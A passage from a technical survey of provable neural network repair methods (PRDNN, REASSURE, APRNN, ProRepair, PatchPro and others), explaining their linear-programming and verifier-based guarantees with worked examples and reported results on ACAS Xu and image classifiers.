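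Every point on a stretch is a weighted average of its two ends, and on a straight line the output is the same average of the outputs at the ends. For example, 2.6 = 0.4·2 + 0.6·3, so f(2.6) = 0.4·f(2) + 0.6·f(3). If the outputs at both ends are at least 0, so is every output in between. The property f(x) ≥ 0 on the whole interval is therefore equivalent to four inequalities:

f(0) = b ≥ 0

f(1) = b + w1 ≥ 0

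f(2) = b + 2·w1 + w2 ≥ 0

f(3) = b + 3·w1 + 2·w2 + w3 ≥ 0

The original values 1, −2, 4 and −4 give outputs of 1, −1, 1 and −1, which violate the second and fourth inequalities. To satisfy the second, b + w1 has to rise by at least 1, so any repair of these four numbers needs a total absolute change of at least 1. Raising w1 from −2 to −1 meets that minimum and gives outputs of 1, 0, 3 and 2. This repair is proved for the whole interval.

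The same argument works with more inputs. A linear region that lies within a box has finitely many corners v1, …, vk, and every point in it is an average of them:

x = λ1·v1 + … + λk·vk, where no λ is negative and they add up to 1

Because the network is linear plus a constant on the region, f(x) is the same average of f(v1), …, f(vk). If the output set is defined by linear inequalities and the output at every corner satisfies them, then so does the output at every point of the region.

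The smallest patch is not always unique. Raising b from 1 to 2 is also a change of size 1, and gives the outputs 2, 0, 2 and 0. This patch moves every output by 1, while the patch to w1 moves f(3) by 3. If the linear program's objective measures only the changes to the weights, the two patches tie. If we instead minimise the largest single change, one solution raises both b and w1 by 1/2.

Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the total change with a linear program, using a standard technique to handle the absolute values. For each change δ, they add an unknown t with t ≥ δ and t ≥ −δ, and minimise the sum of the t's. Goldberger and colleagues used both measures, but thought that the absolute values in the total change ruled out a linear program.

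### What Goldberger and colleagues could repair

In their first experiment, Goldberger and colleagues tried to remove watermarks from a digit classifier. Watermarks are odd images that an owner trains a network to label in an unexpected way, as evidence of ownership. The classifier had 100 of them, and the researchers searched for the smallest change to its 1,500 output weights that would remove them. When they minimised the largest change to any single weight, linear programming could remove all 100 at once, but the network was almost useless afterwards. When they minimised the total change, they used a verifier and stopped at five watermarks because the search became slow. For one watermark, the first measure led to changes in nearly every output weight, and the second to a change in only one.

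They then tried to make an ACAS Xu network satisfy a property on its whole input set. They corrected a known counterexample, used a verifier to find another, added it to the list, and computed the smallest patch that corrected every input on the list. After several days they stopped the program while it was still checking the third patch. They had corrected a few inputs but had not proved that the property held on the whole set.

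### Why earlier layers are harder

Suppose we change the bias of h2 from −1 to −1 + δ. The output at x = 1 becomes

f(1) = −1 + 4·max(0, δ)

This is not linear in δ, because lowering the bias has no effect at x = 1 while raising it does. The bend also moves, from 1 to 1 − δ, so the old corners are no longer the right places to check. With δ = 1/4, the outputs at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0, 2 and 0 and satisfy all four conditions. But the first stretch now ends at 0.75, where the output is −0.5, and the network breaks the property everywhere between 0.5 and 1.

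Goldberger and colleagues handled earlier layers by building a second network whose inputs are the weight changes and giving it to a verifier. Every input on the repair list adds another copy of the later layers to this network, which makes verification much harder.

### PRDNN

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, PRDNN, keeps the bends in place by using two copies of the network. The first copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The second, the value channel, computes the output with the repaired weights. A neuron in the value channel passes on its sum if its counterpart in the activation channel is on, even if the sum is negative, and otherwise outputs zero. Before the repair, the two copies have the same weights, so the pair computes the same function as the original network.

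Changing the value channel can't switch any neuron on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude from this that, for any fixed input, the output is linear in the weights of any one layer of the value channel. They also conclude that the linear regions, and therefore their corners, stay where they were.

The drawback is that the output can jump. If we raise the bias of h2 by 1/4 in the value channel only, h2 still switches on at x = 1, but its value there is 1/4 instead of 0. The output is −1 just to the left of x = 1 and 0 just to the right. PRDNN therefore checks x = 1 twice, once as the end of the first stretch and once as the start of the second, and this patch fails the first check.

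Their theorem on point repair covers any finite list of inputs with linear requirements on the outputs. For a chosen layer of the value channel, the algorithm either returns a network that meets every requirement with the smallest possible change to that layer, or proves that no change to that layer can meet them all. The activation functions may be curved, as long as they have a derivative almost everywhere. For a curved function, the value channel uses the tangent at the point that the activation channel has reached. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

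The theorem on region repair gives the same guarantee for bounded, flat-sided input sets, but only if the activation functions are piecewise linear. The algorithm first lists the linear regions inside the input set, then applies point repair to their corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect the number of regions to grow roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the input set's dimension. Their tool for listing regions handles only lines and flat two-dimensional slices of the input space.

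The first of three tasks used the 752 photographs that SqueezeNet mostly misclassified. PRDNN could correct all the classifications by changing any one of seven layers. It proved that no repair existed in two other layers and ran out of time on the remaining one. The repair that best preserved ordinary accuracy took eight and a half minutes.

The second was a region repair on 100 lines, each running from a clean image of a digit to the same image with added fog. The network had to give the correct class at every point on each line, and so for every amount of fog. The lines contained 16,024 corners. Repairing the last layer took 18 seconds and raised accuracy on a separate set of foggy images from 19.5% to 65.5%. Fine-tuning on random points from the lines reached 79.5% with the better of two settings, so the proof did not make the repair generalise better. With the other setting, one run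 ended close to random guessing.

The third task used property 8 of ACAS Xu, the rule for an intruder behind and to the right. The property covers a five-dimensional box, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of it. Property 8 accepts either of two advisories, but checking only the corners can't prove that one of them always has the best score. Each could have the best score at one corner while a forbidden advisory has the best score in between. They therefore had to make the rule stricter, requiring whichever of the two the network had already favoured.

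PRDNN repaired the slices in 21 seconds by changing the last layer, after proving that changing any other layer would not work. Fine-tuning raised the number of errors in its own training sample from 3 to 181. But PRDNN's proof that the repair is correct covers only the slices. Elsewhere in the box, 290 of 5,466 counterexamples remained, so property 8 is still false for the repaired network.

### REASSURE

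Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that PRDNN makes the output discontinuous and, more broadly, that even a tiny change to one weight can alter the output on distant inputs. Their tool, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds a small network whose output is zero almost everywhere outside the faulty region.

It starts from a failing input and works out the linear region around it. Each neuron contributes one inequality, which states that the neuron stays on or stays off. REASSURE then looks for a correction

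p(x) = c·x + d

such that f(x) + p(x) satisfies the property on the whole region and the largest value of |p(x)| there is as small as possible. This is a linear program with conditions at each corner.

A region with many input variables may have too many corners to list. Fu and Li instead use duality, the standard result that the largest value of a linear function over a region equals the smallest value of a second linear program. The size of the second program depends on the number of inequalities that describe the region, not the number of corners. This lets REASSURE repair regions around digit images with 784 pixels.

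To confine the correction, REASSURE adds a support network g, which outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside. It combines the two as

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

where K is at least as large as |p(x)| on any permitted input. Inside the region g is 1, so the K's cancel and h(x) = p(x). Where g is 0, both ReLUs output zero and the original network is unchanged.

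In the small network, the failure at x = 3 lies in the region from 2 to 3, where f(x) = 5 − 2x. The correction p(x) = 1 changes the output there to 6 − 2x, which falls from 2 to 0. No correction with a smaller maximum works, since f(3) has to rise by 1. If we set the steepness of g to 10, g falls from 1 at x = 2 to 0 at x = 1.9, and the output below 1.9 stays the same. The violation between 0.5 and 1.5 remains until REASSURE patches the other two regions.

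Fu and Li prove five theorems for ReLU networks. They assume that the input set is a union of linear regions and that one list of linear inequalities defines the output set:

| Theorem | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Soundness | The repaired network satisfies the property |
| Completeness | REASSURE always finds a repair |
| Limited side effects | Outputs stay the same on regions that do not touch the patched one, and neighbouring regions that satisfied the property still do |
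| Minimality | No other ReLU network that is linear on the patched region and satisfies the property there has a smaller largest change in output |
| Efficiency | The time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty regions |

The guarantees on side effects and minimality hold only if g is steep enough, and Fu and Li leave open how to calculate the necessary steepness. The method is complete because the correction can cancel f on the region and replace it with a permitted output.

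Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, dispute the first two theorems. In one of their examples, three inputs lie in the same linear region, and the output must be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3, and at most 0.5 at 3.5. These requirements conflict, because on a straight line the output at 3 is the average of the other two and so could not exceed 0.45. REASSURE does not detect the conflict and returns a faulty network. Tao and colleagues add that when two patched regions with different requirements share a border, the output on that border may satisfy neither requirement.

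Fu and Li's proof of soundness assumes a single output set for all inputs. These examples give different inputs different requirements, so they do not refute the proof. But Fu and Li also claim completeness for point repair, which they define with a separate correct output for each input, and the three-input example shows that this claim is too strong.

Fu and Li tested region repair on a simplified collision avoidance network with three inputs. The rule required it to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another program found 87 linear regions that broke the rule, and REASSURE patched them all in about 2.5 seconds. PRDNN also repaired them, but needed 25 seconds to list their corners. To test side effects, Fu and Li checked 79 regions on which the network had obeyed the mirror-image rule for intruders from the right. REASSURE caused no violations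 there in any run, while PRDNN caused violations in up to 8% of the regions when changing the first hidden layer and up to 66% when changing the last.

Such a local repair doesn't generalise. Tao and colleagues used REASSURE to correct how each of three networks classified 100 foggy digits, but the networks' accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits did not rise. PRDNN raised it by 7 to 23 percentage points.

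The patches also make the network much larger. In the smallest of the three networks, which has 89,610 parameters, each patched region adds 164,851 more. Patching 500 regions made another network more than 2,000 times larger, and it then took a minute to classify one image. Fu and Li suggest attaching the patch to a later layer, which needs far fewer parameters. The change is then local in that layer's activation space, but no longer in the input space. They used this version to correct a large image classifier on up to 50 listed photographs, and it succeeded on all of them.

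### APRNN

Tao and colleagues wanted the repaired network to keep the original's structure, so that it would need no extra computation and would work with ordinary verifiers. Their tool, APRNN, lets the bends move but controls where they go.

The user divides the input set into pieces and lists the corners of each. For each piece, APRNN chooses a reference input, records its activation pattern, and requires every corner to have that pattern after the repair. If the sum inside a neuron has the same sign at every corner, it has that sign on the whole piece, because its value at any other point is a weighted average of its values at the corners. This argument applies to each layer in turn, so the network is linear on the piece, and checking the property at the corners is enough to prove it for the whole piece.

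These conditions must be linear in the unknowns, and changing weights in two layers at once would multiply unknowns together. APRNN therefore changes the weights of one layer at a time, along with the biases of that layer and all later ones. It can change several layers in successive rounds. The early rounds only give each piece a single pattern, and the last round enforces the property.

The repair depends heavily on how the user divides the input set. Suppose we treat the interval from 0 to 3 in the small network as one piece, with x = 0 as the reference input. Since h2 and h3 are off at 0, they must also be off at 3, so we can lower both biases to −3. The output is then 1 − 2x, and raising the weight on h1 to −1/3 makes it 1 − x/3, which satisfies the property but removes both bends. If we instead use the pieces from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, each already has a single pattern. (At a bend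 the sum inside a neuron is exactly zero, which fits both on and off.) APRNN can then leave the hidden neurons unchanged and solve the four inequalities for the output weights.

Tao and colleagues prove that any network APRNN returns satisfies the property on every piece if the rounds cover the layers in a valid order. The running time is polynomial in the number of corners and the size of the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that APRNN will find a repair. Fixing the pattern is enough for a proof but not necessary, so a failure may mean only that the reference inputs were badly chosen. In the example with the inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, APRNN finds a repair if the reference inputs allow a bend between them. PRDNN can't, because it keeps all three in their original region.

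The most important experiment used the ACAS Xu network on which PRDNN had repaired slices. Five properties apply to this network, including property 8. Tao and colleagues divided the complete input sets of all five into 27,600 pieces with six corners each. In 102 seconds, APRNN produced a network that satisfies all five properties on every permitted input.

APRNN can also repair large networks if the list of inputs is short. It corrected 50 misclassified photographs in networks with 60 million and 144 million parameters, taking between half an hour and just over an hour each time. PRDNN ran out of memory on all four of these tasks. Repairing the 100 foggy digits with APRNN raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 19 to 32 percentage points, more than repairing them with PRDNN or REASSURE did. Tao and colleagues were testing their own tool, but Thakur is an author of both PRDNN and APRNN,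 so unfamiliarity with PRDNN probably didn't skew the results against it.

### When there are too many corners

A box over n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but about 10²³⁶ for a digit image with 784 pixels. Boxes around images are commonly used to test robustness, that is, whether the network gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly.

Tao and colleagues tested how large a box of inputs APRNN could repair by letting only some pixels vary, each by up to 0.1. With 16 pixels, the box has 65,536 corners, and the repair took 13,193 seconds (about three hours and 40 minutes). When they divided the image into blocks and changed all pixels in a block by the same amount, the largest repair within their time limit had 14 blocks and took more than five hours. The network in these tests had only three layers. Even if the time only doubled with each extra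 pixel, repairing a box over 30 pixels would take almost seven years.

Input sets with few corners can avoid this problem, but they may not contain the inputs the user cares about. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues rotated a foggy 8 by seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees and used the seven images as the corners of an input set. They did this for five such images and repaired the network on all five sets in 59 seconds. The points between the corners are blends of the rotated images, in which several faint 8s overlap. The proof covers these blends, but generally not an 8 rotated by 5 degrees. When they tested the same five images at every whole degree, the repaired network classified 99.3% of the rotated images correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that it classifies other rotations correctly.

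The corner argument needs a network that is exactly linear on each piece, so it does not work with an activation function such as tanh, which has no straight part. APRNN can handle a function that is only partly curved, such as Hardswish, which outputs zero below −3, copies its input above 3, and curves in between. APRNN adds conditions that push the sum inside every neuron below −3 or above 3, which can require large changes. In a digit network with Hardswish, correcting 100 foggy images reduced accuracy on clean images by 25 percentage points.

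Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, also use a linear program but do not require an exact straight line. They enclose the network's output between bounds that depend on the new weights, and require the bounds to satisfy the property. They report robustness repairs on classifiers for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values, and on BERT, a language model used here to classify the sentiment of texts. Because the bounds are wider than the true range of outputs, the linear program may have no solution even when a repair exists. ProRepair, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses a verifier to find which parts of the input set still need repair.

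## Repair with a verifier in the loop

The linear programs described so far prove the property as they compute the patch. A verifier can prove it afterwards by examining the finished network, whether the patch came from Arachne's search, fine-tuning or a guess. If a sound verifier (one whose proofs are always correct) accepts the network, the property holds. Three patches to the small network's output weights on h1 and h2 passed the tests at 0, 1.8 and 3. A verifier would accept the one with weights −1 and 3 and reject the other two.

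If the verifier rejects a repair and returns a counterexample, the repair program can add the counterexample to its list, then repair the network and call the verifier again.

### The counterexample loop

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write region repair as one optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ), subject to f(x) lying in Y for every x in X

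Here θ stands for the network's weights and biases, and J for the cost of a patch, such as its size or the training loss. The problem has one condition for each input in X, so it has infinitely many. The loop works with a finite list instead:

1. Find the cheapest weights that satisfy the property on every listed input.
2. Search the whole of X for a counterexample.
3. Stop if there is none. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 1.

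Boetius and colleagues credit Goldberger and colleagues with an early form of this loop, which was still checking its third patch after several days.

Suppose we repair the small network by changing only the output weight on h1, which is −2, and want the smallest change. The list starts with the known failure at x = 3:

| Round | Listed inputs | Weight on h1 | Worst remaining counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
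| 1 | 3 | −5/3 | x = 1, where f(1) = −2/3 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | −1 | none |

The loop ends after two rounds with the property proved. The patch is the smallest change to this weight that satisfies the property, because a repair for the whole interval must also correct the listed inputs and so can't be smaller than the smallest repair for the list. Boetius and colleagues prove that whenever the loop ends, its repair is the smallest that satisfies the property.

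The loop might not end. In the example, the verifier returned the input with the lowest output, but most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. After round 1, every x between 0.6 and about 1.29 is a counterexample. Suppose the verifier returns 0.8. The smallest change that corrects it sets the weight to −1/0.8 = −1.25, and inputs just above 0.8 still fail. If the verifier then returns 0.9, 0.95 and so on, each time halfway to 1, the weight becomes −1.11, −1.05 and so on, approaching −1 but never reaching it.

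The loop can also run forever without coming close to a repair. Boetius and colleagues describe a model with a single weight θ that outputs θ − x, which must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. The correct repair is θ = 1. If the verifier returns the counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2, θ always stays below 1/2.

### When the loop is certain to end

Boetius and colleagues proved several results about termination:

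| Model | Input set | Counterexample returned | Certain to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst | No |
| Any model | Any | Any | No |

The first two results assume linear requirements on the output. In both cases, a worst counterexample always lies at a corner of the input set. For the single neuron, the verifier must choose a corner if several inputs are equally bad. A listed input can't become a counterexample again, so the loop ends, at the latest, once every corner has been listed.

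The same reasoning covers the small network if we change only its output weights and output bias. The bends stay at 1 and 2, so one of 0, 1, 2 and 3 is always a worst input, and a verifier that returns only these inputs can find at most four counterexamples. If the hidden weights change too, the bends move and the worst input may be somewhere new in every round, so the proof doesn't extend to neural networks in general. The counterexample for unbounded input sets doesn't extend to them either, because it relies on inputs that grow without limit. The case that matters most for repair, a network with a box of inputs, therefore remains open.

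In practice, the theoretical disadvantage of ordinary verifiers seems to matter little. Boetius and colleagues modified a verifier to return the worst counterexample and compared it with the ordinary version, which stops at the first one it finds. On 34 ACAS Xu repairs and 50 repairs of a digit classifier, using the worst counterexamples more often led to a repair in fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that the ordinary version was usually faster overall. On the digit classifier, an adversarial attack found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the ordinary verifier, which then had to run only when the attack found nothing more.

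The theory did lead to a better method for linear models. Some database indexes use small linear models with one input to predict where a record is stored. Since only the two ends of each input interval matter, Boetius and colleagues could replace the loop with a single optimisation problem. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification after repair with this method, compared with 58% and 30% for two tools that use the loop. The new method finds a repair whenever one exists, so the older tools missed many possible repairs.

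### An early tool for collision avoidance

Dong and colleagues combined a verifier with fault localisation in 2020. Their tool first tries to verify the property on the whole input set. If that fails, it splits the set in half and tries each half, repeating until each part is verified or can't be divided further. For each part that still fails, it finds a counterexample and calculates the gradient of the error with respect to each neuron's output. It then holds the output of the neuron with the largest gradient at a constant value, shifted slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and calls the verifier again. It may change up to 5% of the neurons, each up to 50 times.

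The result is a collection of networks. A gate checks which part an input belongs to and sends it to the copy repaired for that part, or to the original network if the part needed no repair. One counterexample was usually enough to guide the repair of a part, probably because the failing inputs in a small part are similar.

Dong and colleagues tested the tool on 36 ACAS Xu tasks: 34 networks that broke property 2 in its original form, one that broke property 7 and one that broke property 8. Each task had between 2 and 22 parts to repair. On average the tool repaired 98.46% of them, changing about three neurons per part. The property was proved on the whole input set in 32 tasks, and in the other four at least one part remained unrepaired. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls in an unrepaired part.

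Repairs took about six minutes on average, and the verifier accounted for 99.98% of that time. The verifier's speed and precision therefore largely determine what such a loop can repair.

### Linear relaxation

Dong and colleagues used a verifier called DeepPoly, which is based on linear relaxation. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the sum z inside a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

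k·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

for any k from 0 to 1. For z between −1 and 2, the upper line is 2(z + 1)/3:

| z | ReLU(z) | Upper line | Lower line, k = 0 | Lower line, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

This is the range of h2 in the small network, where the sum x − 1 runs from −1 to 2. Suppose we want to verify the patch that sets the output weight on h1 to −1. The neuron h1 needs no relaxation, because its sum is never negative. For h3, the sum runs from −2 to 1, and the upper line is x/3. To bound the output from below, we use the lower line for h2, which has a positive output weight, and the upper line for h3, which has a negative one:

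f(x) ≥ 1 − x + 4k(x − 1) − 4x/3

The right-hand side is 1 − 4k at x = 0 and 8k − 6 at x = 3. The first is at least 0 only if k is at most 1/4, and the second only if k is at least 3/4. No k satisfies both conditions, so the relaxation fails to prove the property, even though it is true.

Cutting the interval at 1.5 solves the problem. In the left half, h3 is always off, and with k = 1/4 the bound becomes 1 − x + (x − 1) = 0. In the right half, h2 is always on, and the sum inside h3 runs only from −0.5 to 1, which gives the bound 1 + x/3. Neither bound is negative, so the property holds on the whole interval.

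In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards through the layers, replacing each neuron with its bounding lines until only the inputs remain. This gives a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true output. To find the function's lowest value on a box, the verifier sets each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if negative. It doesn't have to list the corners of the box, which made the linear programs so slow when there were many inputs.

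A verifier that uses only relaxation is sound but not complete, so it may reject a network that has the property because its bounds are too loose. Complete verifiers keep dividing the problem until they find a proof or a counterexample, which can take a very long time.

### ProRepair's target for the features

ProRepair, a 2025 tool by Ma and colleagues, splits the network in two. The early layers turn the input into features, which are the activations at the split, and the last few layers turn the features into outputs. PRDNN and APRNN mostly change the last layers. Ma and colleagues argue that this also changes how the network classifies the features of ordinary inputs, and so can severely reduce accuracy. ProRepair instead leaves the last layers unchanged and trains the early layers to produce better features.

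To repair a single failing input, ProRepair first looks for a box of features that provably yields correct outputs. It starts with a box centred on the input's current features, extending a distance r in each direction. Linear relaxation of the last layers gives a lower bound for each output requirement over the whole box. If any bound is negative, ProRepair moves the centre to the point in the box where the sum of the failing bounds is highest and tries again.

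In the small network, we can make the cut just before the output. The features at x = 3 are then the activations 3, 2 and 1, and the output is linear in them, so the bounds are exact. With r = 0.1, ProRepair's usual setting, two moves are enough:

| Centre of the box | Output at the centre | Lowest output in the box |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| (2.9, 2.1, 0.9) | 0 | −1 |
| (2.8, 2.2, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |

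Every set of features in the last box gives an output of at least 0. ProRepair now trains the early layers by gradient descent to bring the failing input's features close to the box's centre, measured by straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If this distance is at most r, no single feature differs from the centre by more than r, so the features lie inside the box and the output is correct. The proof for the box remains valid because the last layers haven't changed.

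Training aims for the centre of the box, even though any point in the box would do. If it minimised the distance to the box itself, that distance and its gradient would shrink towards zero near the surface, and training could stall just outside.

One way to reach the centre in the small network is to lower the biases of h1 and h3 by 0.2 and raise the bias of h2 by 0.2. The features at x = 3 are then exactly 2.8, 2.2 and 0.8, and f(3) = 1. This patch also corrects most of the other failures. The network originally broke the property on half of the interval, and now breaks it only between 0.7 and 0.9. Its lowest output is −0.2, at x = 0.8.

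### From one input to a whole region

To repair a region, ProRepair repeats this point repair on counterexamples that it finds by relaxing the whole network over the input set. It adds up the requirements' negative lower bounds and picks the input where the total is lowest. This input may not be a real counterexample. For the original small network, the relaxation with k = 1 gives the bound −3 + 2x/3, which is lowest at x = 0, but f(0) = 1, so the property holds there. ProRepair therefore runs the network on each input it picks and repairs only those that fail.

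After each repair it calculates the bounds again. Any part of the input set that still has a negative bound is cut in half. To decide which input variable to cut along, ProRepair gives each variable a score:

score = (width of the variable's range) × (sum of the absolute values of its coefficients in the failing bounds)

The variable with the highest score contributes most to the spread of the bounds. Cutting along it should tighten them, which helps both to find real counterexamples and to prove the property where there are none. Ma and colleagues compared this with always cutting the widest range on ACAS Xu. Repair succeeded on 34 of 36 networks with the widest-range rule, taking 358 steps on average, and on all 36 with the score, taking 150.

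ProRepair returns a network only when the verifier has proved the property on every part, so the method is sound. It returns failure if it finds no safe box of features, if training doesn't correct the listed counterexamples within a set number of steps, or if the number of parts exceeds 10,000. These limits ensure that the loop ends, but a repair may exist even when ProRepair fails.

### Results on regions

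The ACAS Xu test used the strict form of property 2, in which "clear of conflict" must have the lowest score. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks that Ma and colleagues tried, taking between 0.9 and 21 seconds for each and less than five seconds for 32 of them. Relaxation alone has trouble with some of these cases, so the tool also called a complete verifier, first when there were 100 parts and then each time the number doubled.

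APRNN repaired eight of the 36, in 20 to 26 seconds each. Ma and colleagues had to divide the input set for APRNN beforehand, and used somewhat more than 500 parts. ProRepair divided the set automatically, into between 22 and 445 parts. The comparison may understate APRNN's ability, since its developers had used 27,600 parts for five properties. Still, a tool that finds a suitable division by itself is much easier to use.

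The results don't show how much the 36 repaired networks changed in other situations. Ma and colleagues could not measure accuracy because the training and test data for ACAS Xu aren't public. They reported the number of parts instead, which is a poor measure of side effects. Dong and colleagues had compared their repaired networks with the originals on random inputs for which the original obeyed the property, and the two agreed 97.5% of the time.

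Ma and colleagues also tested robustness repairs in which only some of an image's input values could vary. When 16 pixels could vary on a digit classifier, APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average, failed in two of 20 attempts and lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. ProRepair took less than a second. On CIFAR-10, APRNN could handle at most nine varying inputs.

They then let more CIFAR-10 inputs vary and ran ProRepair with three verifiers. The least precise uses interval bounds, which record only the lowest and highest value of each neuron and ignore how neurons depend on each other. For the small network with the weight on h1 at −1, interval bounds put the lowest output at 1 − 3 + 0 − 4 = −6, as if h1 and h3 could be at their highest while h2 is at its lowest. The true minimum is 0. CROWN-Forward and auto-LiRPA both use linear relaxation, and auto-LiRPA is the more precise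 of the two. The table gives the number of successful repairs out of 50:

| Varying inputs | Interval bounds | CROWN-Forward | auto-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 39 | 48 | 49 |
| 100 | 11 | 48 | 48 |
| 160 | 0 | 34 | 41 |

Every column uses the same repair method, so the differences come from the verifier. This is good evidence that better verifiers would extend what ProRepair can repair.

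In the largest test, all 784 pixels of a digit image could vary, and ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. But each pixel could change by only 0.001, a hundredth of the amount allowed in the tests with up to 16 pixels. A box with many dimensions can still be easy to verify if it is very small.

### Relaxation without a proof

A repair method can use a verifier's techniques without proving anything about the repaired network. *VeRe* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses linear relaxation to locate faults. It calculates from the bounds how much each neuron could contribute to a repair, then optimises the weights of the most promising neurons. VeRe reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 98.47% to 0.38% on average, while performance fell by 0.9%. It also "successfully repairs all the 36 tasks" on safety properties.

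The 36 successes are probably weaker than ProRepair's result and are best understood as successes on finite sets of inputs. VeRe's average generalisation on the safety tasks was 99.87%. If the inputs used to measure this came from the properties' input sets, as one would expect, some of the repaired networks still had counterexamples. The ProRepair paper, which has the same lead author, lists VeRe among the methods that give no proof and can't repair regions. To prove that a repaired network satisfies its property, someone would have to run a sound verifier on it.

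PatchPro, a robustness repair tool, gives a proof in only some cases. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) leave the original network unchanged and train a small patch network for each image around which the original needs repair. When an input lies within the permitted distance of that image, the repaired network adds the patch's output to the original output.

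The patch learns directly from the verifier's bounds. For each wrong class, DeepPoly calculates an upper bound on how far its score could exceed the score of the correct class anywhere in the region. The loss is the sum of the positive bounds:

loss = Σ max(0, upper bound on (wrong score − correct score))

A loss of zero proves that no wrong class can score higher than the correct one anywhere in the region. If the loss stays above zero, PatchPro cuts the region in half where the bounds are loosest and continues training. After 25 rounds it returns the network even if some regions remain unproved, whereas ProRepair would return failure. A user therefore has to check whether PatchPro proved every region.

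Chi and colleagues report a repair rate of 100% with no loss of accuracy on three digit classifiers in all 45 settings, which included up to 1,000 images and changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. For large networks, DeepPoly's bounds become too loose and take too much computation, so PatchPro works with features near the end of the network and estimates their range from attacked images. Because features may fall outside the sampled range, Chi and colleagues state that these repairs carry no guarantee.

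### Proving that similar people get the same decision

ProF, the method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), applies verification to individual fairness. This property requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in protected features, and it can also cover pairs with small differences in other features. ProF starts from a list of people whom the network treats unfairly. For each of them, the input set contains every similar person, whereas earlier fairness repairs used only sampled pairs.

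ProF first trains the early layers to make the features of similar people more alike, by shrinking the interval bounds on those features. This reduces unfairness but may not remove it. A solver then changes the last layer so that the decision is provably the same across each input set. Interval bounds would require larger changes than necessary in this step, because they include combinations of features that no person has, so ProF uses linear bounds, which capture how the features vary together. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

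On four datasets, ProF reduced unfairness by an average of 95.93% across all the people in the data, compared with 71.44% for the best rival method. The proof covers only the listed people and those similar to them, and the improvement for everyone else was only measured in tests.

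## Does localisation find the cause of the fault?

Supporters of targeted patches claim that the neurons or weights they select cause the fault. Provable repair doesn't depend on this claim. PRDNN, for example, can try one layer after another, and its proof is valid for whichever layer it changes. This is the first point on which the two sides disagree.

Calling a weight "responsible" for a fault can mean that the weight produced the fault or that changing it can remove the fault. In the small network, raising the output weight on h1 from −2 to −1 makes the property f(x) ≥ 0 hold everywhere, and so does raising the output bias from 1 to 2 instead. Now suppose the network was correct until someone lowered one of these two numbers. The weight produced the fault if it used to be −1, and the bias did if it used to be 2. The damaged network is the same in both cases, so no score calculated from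 it can show which number produced the fault.

Most trained networks don't have a history like this, because training sets all the weights together. Sohn and colleagues leave open whether a network contains a "fault" at all. Vares and Johnson write that wrong predictions come from a combination of the network's structure, the input data and the interactions among neurons.

It is easier to test whether a change can remove the fault than to find what caused it, but changes in many different places may remove it. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, changing any one of seven layers could correct the network's classifications of all 752 photographs.

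### A fault planted in a known place

To test whether a method finds the weight that produced a fault, researchers have to plant the fault themselves. Sohn and colleagues did this for the revised version of Arachne. They picked one weight at random from those with an above-average gradient and added random noise until at least 0.1% of the test images changed class. Arachne then ranked the weights. The table shows how often the damaged weight ranked above another weight chosen at random, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

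| Network | Full score | Gradient alone | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.481 |
| Clothing | 0.995 | 0.924 | 0.473 |
| Traffic signs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |

Both scores were far better than chance, but the experiment's design raised them. If half of all weights had an above-average gradient, a method that merely ranked this half first would score 0.75. Even a score of 0.995 doesn't put the damaged weight near the top. The clothing classifier has about 79,000 weights, so on average more than 400 of them would have ranked higher, whereas Arachne changed about eight weights in its repairs of this network.

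### Chosen weights against random ones

Most other experiments repair the selected weights, then repair a different selection and compare the results. They test only whether changing the selected weights can remove the fault.

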